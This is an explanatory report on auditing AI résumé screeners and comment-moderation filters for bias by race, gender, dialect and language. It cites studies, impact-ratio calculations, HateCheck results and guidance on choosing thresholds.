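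Claude 3 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, had no significant race gap. It still gave different answers in 2,282 pairs, and it selected only about a quarter of candidates for callbacks. About one in five of its callbacks therefore went to a candidate whose résumé was rejected when it carried a name associated with the other racial group.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of résumés, changing only the names on the résumés. The factual sentences stayed much the same, but the sentence judging the candidate's fit for the job varied more, especially in the three open-weight models. The largest changes were in a small share of cases. They call this pattern symmetric instability, as opposed to directional bias, which favours one group.

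Some of this instability may be random. Even at a temperature of 0, a model can give different answers to the same request because of small differences in how the computer carries out the arithmetic. Nghiem and colleagues therefore ran every request twice with the same name and compared the variation between runs with the variation between names. Gao and colleagues do not report such a check, so nobody can tell how many of Llama's 3,643 disagreements came from the names. But random variation should favour each group about equally often, so it cannot explain why Black-named candidates won so many more of the disagreements.

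The staffing firm should run the same check. If 15 percent of the screener's answers change when the firm swaps the names and 12 percent change when it repeats the request unchanged, most of the instability is noise. That noise would still be a serious fault, because applicants would lose interviews by chance.

### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92.1 percent of White-named candidates and 89.9 percent of Black-named ones, an impact ratio of 0.98 (89.9 ÷ 92.1). It easily passes the US four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.8, although its bias is highly statistically significant.

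| Model and comparison | Lower selection rate | Higher selection rate | Impact ratio | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | Black names, 89.9% | White names, 92.1% | 0.98 | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, race | White names, 40.5% | Black names, 43.5% | 0.93 | 143 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | Men, 22.1% | Women, 27.9% | 0.79 | 1,535 |

Gao and colleagues' figures allow 27 such comparisons, 14 for race and 13 for gender. Claude 3 Haiku's gender ratio is the only one below 0.8, and the other 26 ratios are at least 0.93.

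GPT-3.5-turbo passes partly because it rejects so few people. With the same 2.12-point gap, it would fail the rule if it selected fewer than about 9.5 percent of candidates. At that gap, an employer that interviews one applicant in 20 would have a ratio of about 0.65. The disparity also looks larger in rejection rates, since the model turned down Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones.

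The rule can also raise a false alarm when the numbers are small. If an employer interviews 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.75, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. A vendor should therefore report the ratio with the gap and a significance test.

In a paired audit, both groups have identical qualifications. Employers usually calculate impact ratios from real applicants, as in the bias audits that New York City requires. Those ratios also depend on how qualified each group's applicants are, even when the screener's error rates are equal across groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites a study of about 400,000 real candidates on a commercial hiring platform. The study, whose researchers were affiliated with the platform, found ratios of 0.93 between Black and White candidates and 0.98 between women and men. A paired audit is better for testing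 whether the screener reacts to names, but only real selection rates show what happens to the people who apply.

### Checking race and gender together

A screener can treat Black and White candidates equally on average, and men and women equally on average, while treating Black men badly. The figures below are invented.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 50% | 38% | 44% |
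| Black names | 38% | 50% | 44% |
| Average | 44% | 44% | |

The impact ratio is 1 for both race and gender, but Black men and White women are selected at 0.76 times the rate of Black women and White men.

Webster cites an experiment by An and colleagues in which several leading models gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. In Webster's own tests for a human-resources job, the slower version of Google's Gemini scored the same résumé 6.4 points out of 100 lower with a Black man's name than with no name, and 2 points higher with a Black woman's name. The result for Black men was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it may be due to chance. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used profiles from a European freelance marketplace and found little discrimination against minority groups on average. However,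 the weight their model gave to skills and experience varied between combinations of groups.

The staffing firm can check this by giving each résumé four names, one for each combination of race and gender, and calculating the selection rate for each. It needs more résumés than for a single comparison, because each gap is calculated from fewer answers and more gaps could look significant by chance.

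### Checking that the screener can tell candidates apart

A tool that gives everybody the same score would pass every test described so far. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and tested for it in 13 model versions from eight public chat platforms. Each model scored three résumés from 1 to 100, first for the job the candidate was applying for and then for the other two candidates' jobs. The résumés came from a finance manager, a human-resources manager and a call-centre manager who wanted a senior job in fraud prevention.

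| Scores for the human-resources job | Human-resources résumé | Call-centre résumé | Finance résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, fast version | 83 | 61 | 24 |
| Grok, fast version | 92 | 92 | 89 |

In the bias test, the fast version of Grok looked almost perfectly neutral. For the finance and human-resources jobs, the scores for all six combinations of race and gender were the same as for the nameless résumé. In the second test, this version's scores barely depended on whether the candidate suited the job, which may explain the neutral result.

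Webster then wrote two résumés for a finance director's job, both for applicants who had worked only in the service industry. One was well written. The other was full of nonsensical uses of financial terms, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave the well-written résumé 15 points and the nonsensical one 92. The slower version of Mistral's Le Chat gave them 10 and 89.5. ChatGPT's fast version gave both low scores and described the second as satirical or incoherent.

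These results are for free consumer products in mid-2025, and most vendors would use a different model and prompt. The tests are still easy to copy. The staffing firm can score a cook's résumé for the billing clerk's job, then add some accounting terms and score it again. This takes a few minutes, so the firm may as well do it before spending money on thousands of pairs.

### When the job advertisement changes the result

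In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) deliberately changed the wording of the job description, which most audits keep fixed or draw from real advertisements. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Each model acted as a recruitment agent and scored from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate.

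In the gender experiment, 20 advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The average score for women was 6.72 with the competitive wording and 7.53 with the supportive wording. For men the averages were 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sets also advertised different jobs, but the difference in women's scores remained when the models were given the descriptions without the job titles.

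In the race experiment, each job had two advertisements. One invited candidates from under-represented backgrounds and promised a structured evaluation. The other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style, criteria that sociologists have linked to excluding people by race and class.

| Candidate's stated race or ethnicity | Inclusive advertisement | "Cultural fit" advertisement | Change |
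|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

The White candidate had the lowest average score with both advertisements, and the "cultural fit" wording brought the groups' averages closer together, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger falls as a penalty on non-White candidates. The averages also hide differences between models. Mistral scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones with the "cultural fit" wording, while Gemma 3 scored some non-White candidates as much as 2.03 points above White ones with the inclusive wording.

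The effect on a real screener is probably smaller than in the study. The prompt stated the candidate's race or gender and gave no information about qualifications, so the models had little else to base a recommendation on. Recommending a job to a person is also a different task from choosing among applicants. Still, the staffing firm cannot control how its customers write their advertisements, so it would be sensible to test several styles. If the gap between groups changes with the wording, the firm can warn customers or rewrite the job description before giving it to the model.

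### Realistic prompts and anonymous résumés

Many vendors add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on open and closed models. When the model saw little more than a résumé, the race and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero. With the same instructions, the gaps grew to as much as 12 percentage points after the researchers added details that a real prompt might contain, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, adding details about Meta increased the race gap from 2 to 11 points.

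All the significant gaps favoured Black and female candidates. The researchers removed phrases about diversity from Meta's description, but the gaps remained about as large. Asking some closed models to explain their reasoning removed the race gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. A vendor can't easily predict such effects, so it should test with its customers' actual prompts.

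The explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) also found that asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average gap between groups, although it narrowed the gap for some of the 18 models tested.

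Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether vendors can solve the problem by removing names. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, with different languages, activities, volunteer work and hobbies but no names. The models could identify the intended ethnic group almost perfectly, mostly from the languages. They could also work out the intended gender from activities and hobbies. Résumés suggesting Chinese or White men tended to do best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian candidates did worst. When the models scored résumés one by one, Malay women ranked lowest on average.

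Some of these details might matter to an employer, since a robotics club could suggest technical skill. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on four models in which only the language differed. None of the advertisements asked for a particular language, and the Chinese version won most often in all four models. The details were deliberately stereotypical, so the study does not show how often real applicants lose out this way. But if the staffing firm offers to hide names, the study gives it good reason to repeat its audit on anonymous résumés.

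### Repairing the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried a repair that works on a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They ran the model on invented applications from Black and White candidates and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, *u*, that represents race inside the model. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model reads a real résumé, the repair changes each activation *v* to

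*v*′ = *v* − Σ (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*,

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far the activation lies along a direction, *b* is the midpoint between the two groups, and the sum covers both directions. Suppose the White average is 3 and the Black average is 1, so the midpoint is 2. A résumé that measures 2.8 moves to 2, and so does one that measures 0.9. The later layers then see no difference between them along that direction.

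The researchers tested the repair on four open-weight models, and the remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The repair also reduced the bias that appeared when they left names unchanged and instead mentioned membership of an alumni network from a historically Black college or a mostly White university. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, by less than half a point for two of the models, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

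A vendor can make this repair only on a model it has downloaded, and it needs someone with the skill to do the work. The method handled only two races and two genders, and most of the test prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, so a vendor should repeat its paired audit after the repair.

This repair acts while the model is making its decision, so later training cannot undo it, whereas Steed and colleagues applied SentDebias before fine-tuning.

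### Why the studies disagree

Some of these studies found large biases and others found almost none. Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications under different names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, their yes-or-no test found a pooled gap of 0.2 points between Black and White names, and the margin of error excluded a gap much larger than half a point.

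| Study | How the model learned the group | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Names | Yes or no |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names | Score, yes or no, and ranking |
| Karvonen and Marks | Names, or a college | Yes or no, in a detailed prompt |
| Webster | Names and matching email addresses | Score from 1 to 100 |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities and hobbies | Score, or a choice between two |
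| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | A stated race or gender | Score from 1 to 10 |

Part of the difference is probably due to how much other information the model had about each candidate. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated a candidate's race or gender but gave no work history, while Vohra and Ravikiran used full résumés and changed only the name. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for Sivakumar's and Abdullah X's results, that stereotypes matter most when a model has little else to judge by.

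The type of answer also affects what a test can detect. A yes-or-no question detects only changes that push somebody across the cut-off, while a score can detect smaller ones. If a name lowers a candidate's score from 9 to 8, the candidate still gets an interview from an employer with a cut-off of 7, but may lose it if the employer interviews only the top scorer. When models rank candidates, they also tend to favour the one listed first. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, this advantage was about as large as any effect of race or gender, or larger. The staffing firm should test the kind of answer its customers will use, with the same cut-off.

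Model size may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Llama-3.1-8B gave different results within 15.2 percent of the race pairs used by Gao and colleagues, compared with 3.7 percent for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. But Tan and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and bias in the 18 models they tested.

Some studies' results also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Gao and colleagues tested the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. Gao and colleagues found a significant preference for Black names of 1.04 percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran found a difference in the same direction on a five-point scale, but it was too small to be significant. Their hiring test had only 12 different résumés, while Gao and colleagues used thousands of job advertisements and could detect smaller effects.

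Older results may be a poor guide to current products. Wilson and Caliskan found in 2024 that White-associated names were favored in 85 percent of comparisons and that Black men did worst. Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that this study tested systems that retrieve résumés by converting text into lists of numbers and comparing them. A vendor that still uses such a system to search a database of candidates should test it separately from the model that writes the scores.

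### Open-weight and closed models compared

The earlier estimate of marginal risk depended on whether closed models treat applicants more fairly than open-weight ones. Gao and colleagues did not design their study to answer this question, but their panel contains seven of each. The table gives the size of each gap regardless of which group the model favoured.

| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
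|---|---|---|
| Median race gap | 1.04 points | 0.40 points |
| Median gender gap | 0.67 points | 1.13 points (six models) |
| Median share of race pairs with different answers | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Lowest and highest share | 2.3% and 15.2% | 3.8% and 9.5% |

The open-weight models had larger race gaps and smaller gender gaps than the closed models. They included both the most consistent model, Gemma-4-31B, and the least consistent, Llama-3.1-8B, so a vendor's choice among open-weight models would have mattered more than its choice between open and closed.

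The comparison is rough because the models differ in age and size, and the only one from 2023 is closed. The figures for GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, also look odd. It answered yes for 13 percent of candidates in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and job advertisements, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Other studies do not show a clear advantage for either kind. Karvonen and Marks produced similar biases in both by adding realistic details, and Tan and colleagues found that models from the same family often differed widely. This evidence fits a small marginal risk better than a large one.

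Researchers can learn more about where a bias came from when the publisher releases more than the finished model. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open-weight models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. Each model chose between two candidates for a job, and the researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. After this training, the models were 3.6 percent less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten showed this change.

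Ai2 also releases versions of Olmo saved between the stages of training, so Bone and colleagues could trace most of the change in Olmo to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. That stage brought the largest improvement in matching candidates to jobs, so a publisher could not simply leave it out. The publisher could look for the examples that led the model to favor younger people, and so could outsiders, because Ai2 releases Olmo's training data.

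## Testing a content moderation filter

A comment filter is in one way easier to test than a résumé screener, because the forum can read the comments the filter hid. However, two people may judge the same comment differently. A filter's mistakes also tend to affect the same few groups.

### Building a filter from public parts

The forum in the earlier example needs a base model, a set of labelled comments and a threshold. It could take the comments from a public competition by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, which used about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. The forum fine-tunes the model to give each comment a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for comments that resemble the abusive examples. It then hides every comment that scores above the threshold, perhaps 0.5.

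The forum could also download a finished classifier. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the most widely used open classifier is Detoxify, which was trained on data from three of Jigsaw's competitions. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

Many websites sent their comments to Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score text for toxicity. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. In the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the forum software Discourse recommend general language models as a replacement.

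Jigsaw had also retrained Perspective's model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. A forum that kept the same threshold could have had a more lenient filter without knowing it.

A downloaded filter avoids both problems, but slurs and coded insults change, so a forum that never updates its copy will gradually miss more abuse.

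### Filters that read a written policy

Newer filters take their rules from a written policy describing what the forum prohibits. The model processes the policy together with each comment and determines whether the comment violates it. To change the rules, the forum edits the policy instead of relabelling thousands of comments.

Meta's Llama Guard is an open-weight model of this kind that comes with its own list of hazards. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and a developer can turn the answer into a score by comparing the probabilities of the two words:

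score = *p*(unsafe) ÷ (*p*(unsafe) + *p*(safe)).

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as the latest version. In Meta's own tests, which NVIDIA reproduces, it caught 69 percent of unsafe English text and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe text. In other languages, it caught 43 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent. Meta tested it on answers written by chatbots, so the rates for forum comments may be quite different.

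OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, both under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model reasons about the moderation policy before it answers, and a moderator can read the reasoning. The larger version fits on a single high-end graphics processor, according to OpenAI's model page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for services used by teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

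The table gives the main results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). ToxicChat is a public set of messages that people sent to a chatbot.

| Model | All policies applied correctly | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
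| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, a closed model | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The scores in the first column look low because OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right 48 percent of the time.

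OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. The model is also slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that its similar internal model checks. A forum that already has a small fine-tuned filter may therefore want to keep it and use the larger model for difficult cases.

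These figures don't show whether the filter treats groups equally. OpenAI's fairness test, BBQ, uses questions designed to expose stereotypes, its language test uses general-knowledge questions, and neither involves applying a policy to a comment.

### Who pays for each kind of mistake

When a filter wrongly flags a harmless comment, the writer loses a place in the discussion. When the filter misses an abusive comment, the target has to read it and may stop taking part. The same group can suffer both errors if the filter hides its members' conversations about themselves but leaves up insults against them that contain no obvious slur.

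*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both errors on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. The general-purpose models in the table received the same instructions.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
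| GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Llama and Mistral flagged a post whose writer said that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. OLMo let through the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools."

Four open-weight filters built for moderation flagged fewer harmless items than the general open-weight models did on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it missed were outside its intended scope.

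The general open-weight models are from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model may lean the other way. The order of the options in the prompt can also matter. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the model's leaning reversed in 4 of 12 tests, all involving Gemma or OLMo. A forum should test again whenever it changes its prompt.

### How researchers found the bias

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores because they named an identity. This happened because some identity terms appeared disproportionately often in abusive comments in the training data.

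Suppose a training set has 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 are abusive. The word "gay" appears in 300 abusive comments and 200 harmless ones. A comment chosen at random has a 10 percent chance of being abusive, but one that contains the word has a 60 percent chance. A model that relies on the word will therefore often be right on this data, but it will also flag harmless comments from people describing themselves. The developer would have to add 2,500 harmless comments containing the word to reduce the 60 percent chance to 10 percent.

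The problem barely affects overall accuracy, because few comments contain any one identity term. Dixon and colleagues proposed measuring the bias directly with artificial test sentences. A tester can put different identity terms into the same harmless sentence and compare the scores. Better labels alone may not fix the problem, because the association can also come from the base model, as Steed and colleagues found with Wikipedia comments.

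The following year, Sap and colleagues studied African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. They found that markers of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets, and that models trained on those datasets reproduced the correlation. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), tweets in the dialect or by people who identified themselves as African American were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive.

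Sap and colleagues also found in an experiment that labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. Some of the bias therefore came from labellers who misread the dialect. In 2019, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found higher rates of predicted abuse for African American English in all five, so the problem was not limited to one group of labellers.

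### Dialect and identity terms in recent tests

Open classifiers still have the dialect problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a popular model from the company behind Detoxify. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These averages don't show how many harmless comments a forum would hide, because that depends on how many score above the forum's threshold.

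*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) comes closer to measuring wrong flags, although it tested models that detect emotions rather than abuse. African American annotators fluent in African American English labelled the tweets that used the dialect heavily. By their labels, GPT and BERT models wrongly detected anger in these tweets more than twice as often as in tweets in general American English. A forum that used such a model's anger detection as a sign of abuse would repeat this error in its moderation.

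There is much less evidence on how dialect affects filters that read a policy. OpenAI published no dialect results for gpt-oss-safeguard, and Hu did not break down errors by dialect or group.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin.

| Share of sentences flagged | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
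|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Mentions of women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Mentions of cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Mentions of transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |

Every sentence in this comparison had already set off at least one simpler filter of the kind developers use to clean training data, and some were probably harmful, so these rates are not false positive rates. The groups' sentences also differed in subject. Llama Guard flagged 95.9 percent of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, but a list of sexual words matched 99.3 percent of the same sentences, so many of them may have come from pornography or sexual advertising.

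Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences to decide whether a document should stay in a training set, and would have kept 91.3 percent of what the three filters flagged. Forum moderators might reasonably be stricter. The share would probably also be lower in ordinary text, because the researchers had chosen many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

### What HateCheck can isolate

Testing whether an identity term alone changes a filter's decision requires sentences that differ only in that term. HateCheck, a public test set from 2021, has 3,728 short English cases of 29 types, including threats, misspelled insults and hate speech quoted by someone who condemns it. Many cases come from templates that its makers filled in with terms for seven different groups.

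Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four recent Chinese models. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 95 percent. Wang and Song then looked at 325 hateful templates that cover all seven groups, and calculated for each group

excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six),

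where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, the template adds 1 to the women's total. If it misses the sentence for every group, the template adds nothing.

The excess for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. In Hy4's explanations, "I really can't stand women like you" was personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people was hate speech. Its verdicts on the two sentences also differed, though the explanations may not reflect how it reached them.

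This result is compatible with the higher flag rates for women in the Common Crawl test, because a filter can flag a mention of women for sexual content and miss an insult that contains no sexual word or slur.

Wang and Song also gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women shrank slightly in two models, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition did not mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess error for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of its explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. A forum that writes a policy should therefore test the filter on every group the policy leaves out, as well as on the groups it lists.

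Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama 3 was wrong on 71 percent of HateCheck's reclaimed slurs and on 94 percent of the cases that quote hate speech to condemn it. It missed only 5 percent of hateful slurs. Mistral did better on the reclaimed slurs but missed 39 percent of the hateful ones.

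Newer models handle quotation better. Of the four models in Wang and Song's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash did worst on quotation, getting 27 of 173 cases wrong, or 16 percent. Reclaimed slurs remain a problem, and they accounted for 8 of the 13 harmless cases about Black people that GLM-5.3-Flash flagged. HateCheck has been public for five years, so newer models may have seen its cases in training. A forum should therefore add some cases of its own.

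Closed commercial services have these faults too. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed hate speech in coded language and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

### Languages other than English

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, warned in its 2023 report *Lost in Translation* that language models work less well in languages with little text online. Developers often fill the gap with machine-translated text, which can contain errors and phrases that native speakers would not use.

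Perspective covered 18 languages, but not equally well. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites an earlier study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. At almost any threshold, a forum would have hidden the English word and left the Hindi one. Scores can also be too high, since Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Detoxify covers only seven languages.

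In *AfriGuard* (2026), Azime, Alabi and colleagues tested filters in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. They used a language model to help write scenarios for each country, and native speakers checked them and labelled the prompts. About half the prompts were unsafe, so random guessing would give an F1 score of about 50 percent. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1 percent or lower. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma did better than the 27-billion-parameter version, so a vendor cannot assume that a larger filter will do better.

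The prompts were requests to a chatbot, and forum comments might be easier or harder to classify. Still, filters that barely beat guessing in this test are a poor choice for a Hausa forum unless they do much better on that forum's comments. Azime and colleagues also fine-tuned small filters on their data, which includes roughly 950 training prompts per language and additional machine-generated ones. These filters were competitive with models up to 30 times larger. Anyone with a suitable open-weight model and local speakers could try the same.

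### Moving the threshold

Suppose 5,000 comments a month on the forum mention a particular identity group, and 100 of them are abusive. The filter wrongly hides 1 percent of harmless comments across the forum. At that rate, it would hide 49 of the 4,900 harmless comments that mention the group. But its false positive rate for these comments is 4 percent, so it hides 196 of them.

The owner can raise the threshold until the rate for this group is 1 percent as well. The figures below are invented.

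| Threshold | Harmless comments hidden | Abusive comments hidden | Abusive comments missed | Harmless share of hidden comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 196 | 90 | 10 | 69% |
| 0.7 | 98 | 78 | 22 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 49 | 60 | 40 | 45% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 147 harmless comments and leaves up 30 more abusive ones. To choose between them, the owner has to decide how many wrongly hidden comments are as bad as one missed insult. If that number is *λ*, then

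cost = harmless comments hidden + *λ* × abusive comments missed.

Hu uses a version of this formula with rates instead of counts. Among the thresholds in the table, the formula gives the lowest value at 0.9 when *λ* is 1, at 0.7 when *λ* is 5, and at 0.5 when *λ* is 10. The choice of *λ* is a judgement about people's interests, and people whose comments are removed may choose a different value from people who read the insults.

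If the owner raises the threshold for the whole forum, the filter misses more abuse against everyone. If the owner raises it only for comments about this group, the filter misses more abuse against the group. Fine-tuning on more harmless comments about the group may reduce wrong flags without letting more abuse through, but the owner has to check for both wrong flags and missed abuse afterwards.

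Owners also tend to misread the scores. A score of 0.9 does not usually mean that a comment has a 90 percent chance of being abusive. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores on data that was half toxic. Even if 0.9 meant 90 percent there, which is odds of 9 to 1, only 2 percent of the comments in this example are abusive. The odds become

9 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.18,

or a probability of about 16 percent. A threshold copied from another website can therefore have very different results, and the forum should set its own using its own comments.

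Language models used as filters are also often overconfident. Hu corrected this by dividing each model's log-odds by a single number, which ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 depending on the model. Dividing by 2.7 turns a stated probability of 99 percent into 85 percent. The correction cut the error in the stated probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6, which makes a threshold easier to interpret. It did not change how the comments ranked, so the filter became no better at distinguishing abuse from harmless speech.

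### Testing the forum's own filter

The forum should start with its own comments, because public test sets lack its slang, in-jokes and usual arguments. A random sample contains little abuse, so sampling hidden and visible comments separately is more efficient. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter in the example hides 286 comments about the group and leaves up 4,714. If the forum checks 200 of the hidden comments and finds 137 harmless, it can estimate that the filter wrongly hid about 196 of the 286.

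Missed abuse is much harder to count. Only 10 of the 4,714 visible comments are abusive, so a sample of 500 will contain about one. Finding one in 500 is compatible with a total of almost no missed comments or as many as about 50. The forum can narrow this range by reading more of the comments that scored just below the threshold, as long as it corrects for oversampling them when it calculates the rate. Reports from members also help, although some targets of abuse leave without reporting it.

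People from the affected groups should label the comments that concern them, and speakers of a dialect or language should label comments written in it. Several people should read each comment, along with the surrounding conversation, without seeing the filter's score. The forum can then calculate the false positive rate and the share of abuse missed for each group and language. It should separate comments by members of a group from comments about the group, since a filter can be fair to one and not the other. To tell which group a commenter belongs to, the forum usually has to rely on what commenters choose to say about themselves, because guessing a person's race from their writing would repeat the filter's mistake.

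HateCheck covers what the sample is too small to measure. With a small filter, the forum can run all 3,728 cases in a few minutes and check the results for each type of case and each group. It should then write similar cases for its own subject. A forum for people recovering from addiction might test "I was a junkie for ten years" against "You'll always be a junkie". The forum still needs the sample even if the filter scores well on these cases, because simple sentences don't show how often a fault occurs in real discussions.

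Once the filter is running, appeals can reveal some of its mistakes. If moderators restore many comments that contain the same word, the filter probably gives that word too much weight. But appeals reveal only wrongly hidden comments, not ones the filter missed, and members can't appeal if nobody tells them that a comment is hidden. If one in ten of the 196 members who lose harmless comments appeals, the forum will hear from about 20 of them. Members of groups that expect to be ignored may appeal less often.

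### When people disagree about what counts as abuse

All these rates assume that somebody knows which comments are abusive. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to label posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. The participants were Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women, and each labelled a slur aimed at their own group. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

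*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people, where annotators disagreed 94 percent as much as they would have by labelling at random. When the researchers asked about reporting a post as hate speech, alpha was 0.18 if annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group and 0.15 if they assumed that the writer did not.

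The study was small and recruited from networks of AI researchers, so the values could differ elsewhere. Interviews suggested that family and personal history affected how people read the words. If so, a forum that asks one Black moderator about a slur may well get a different answer than if it had asked a colleague from the same community.

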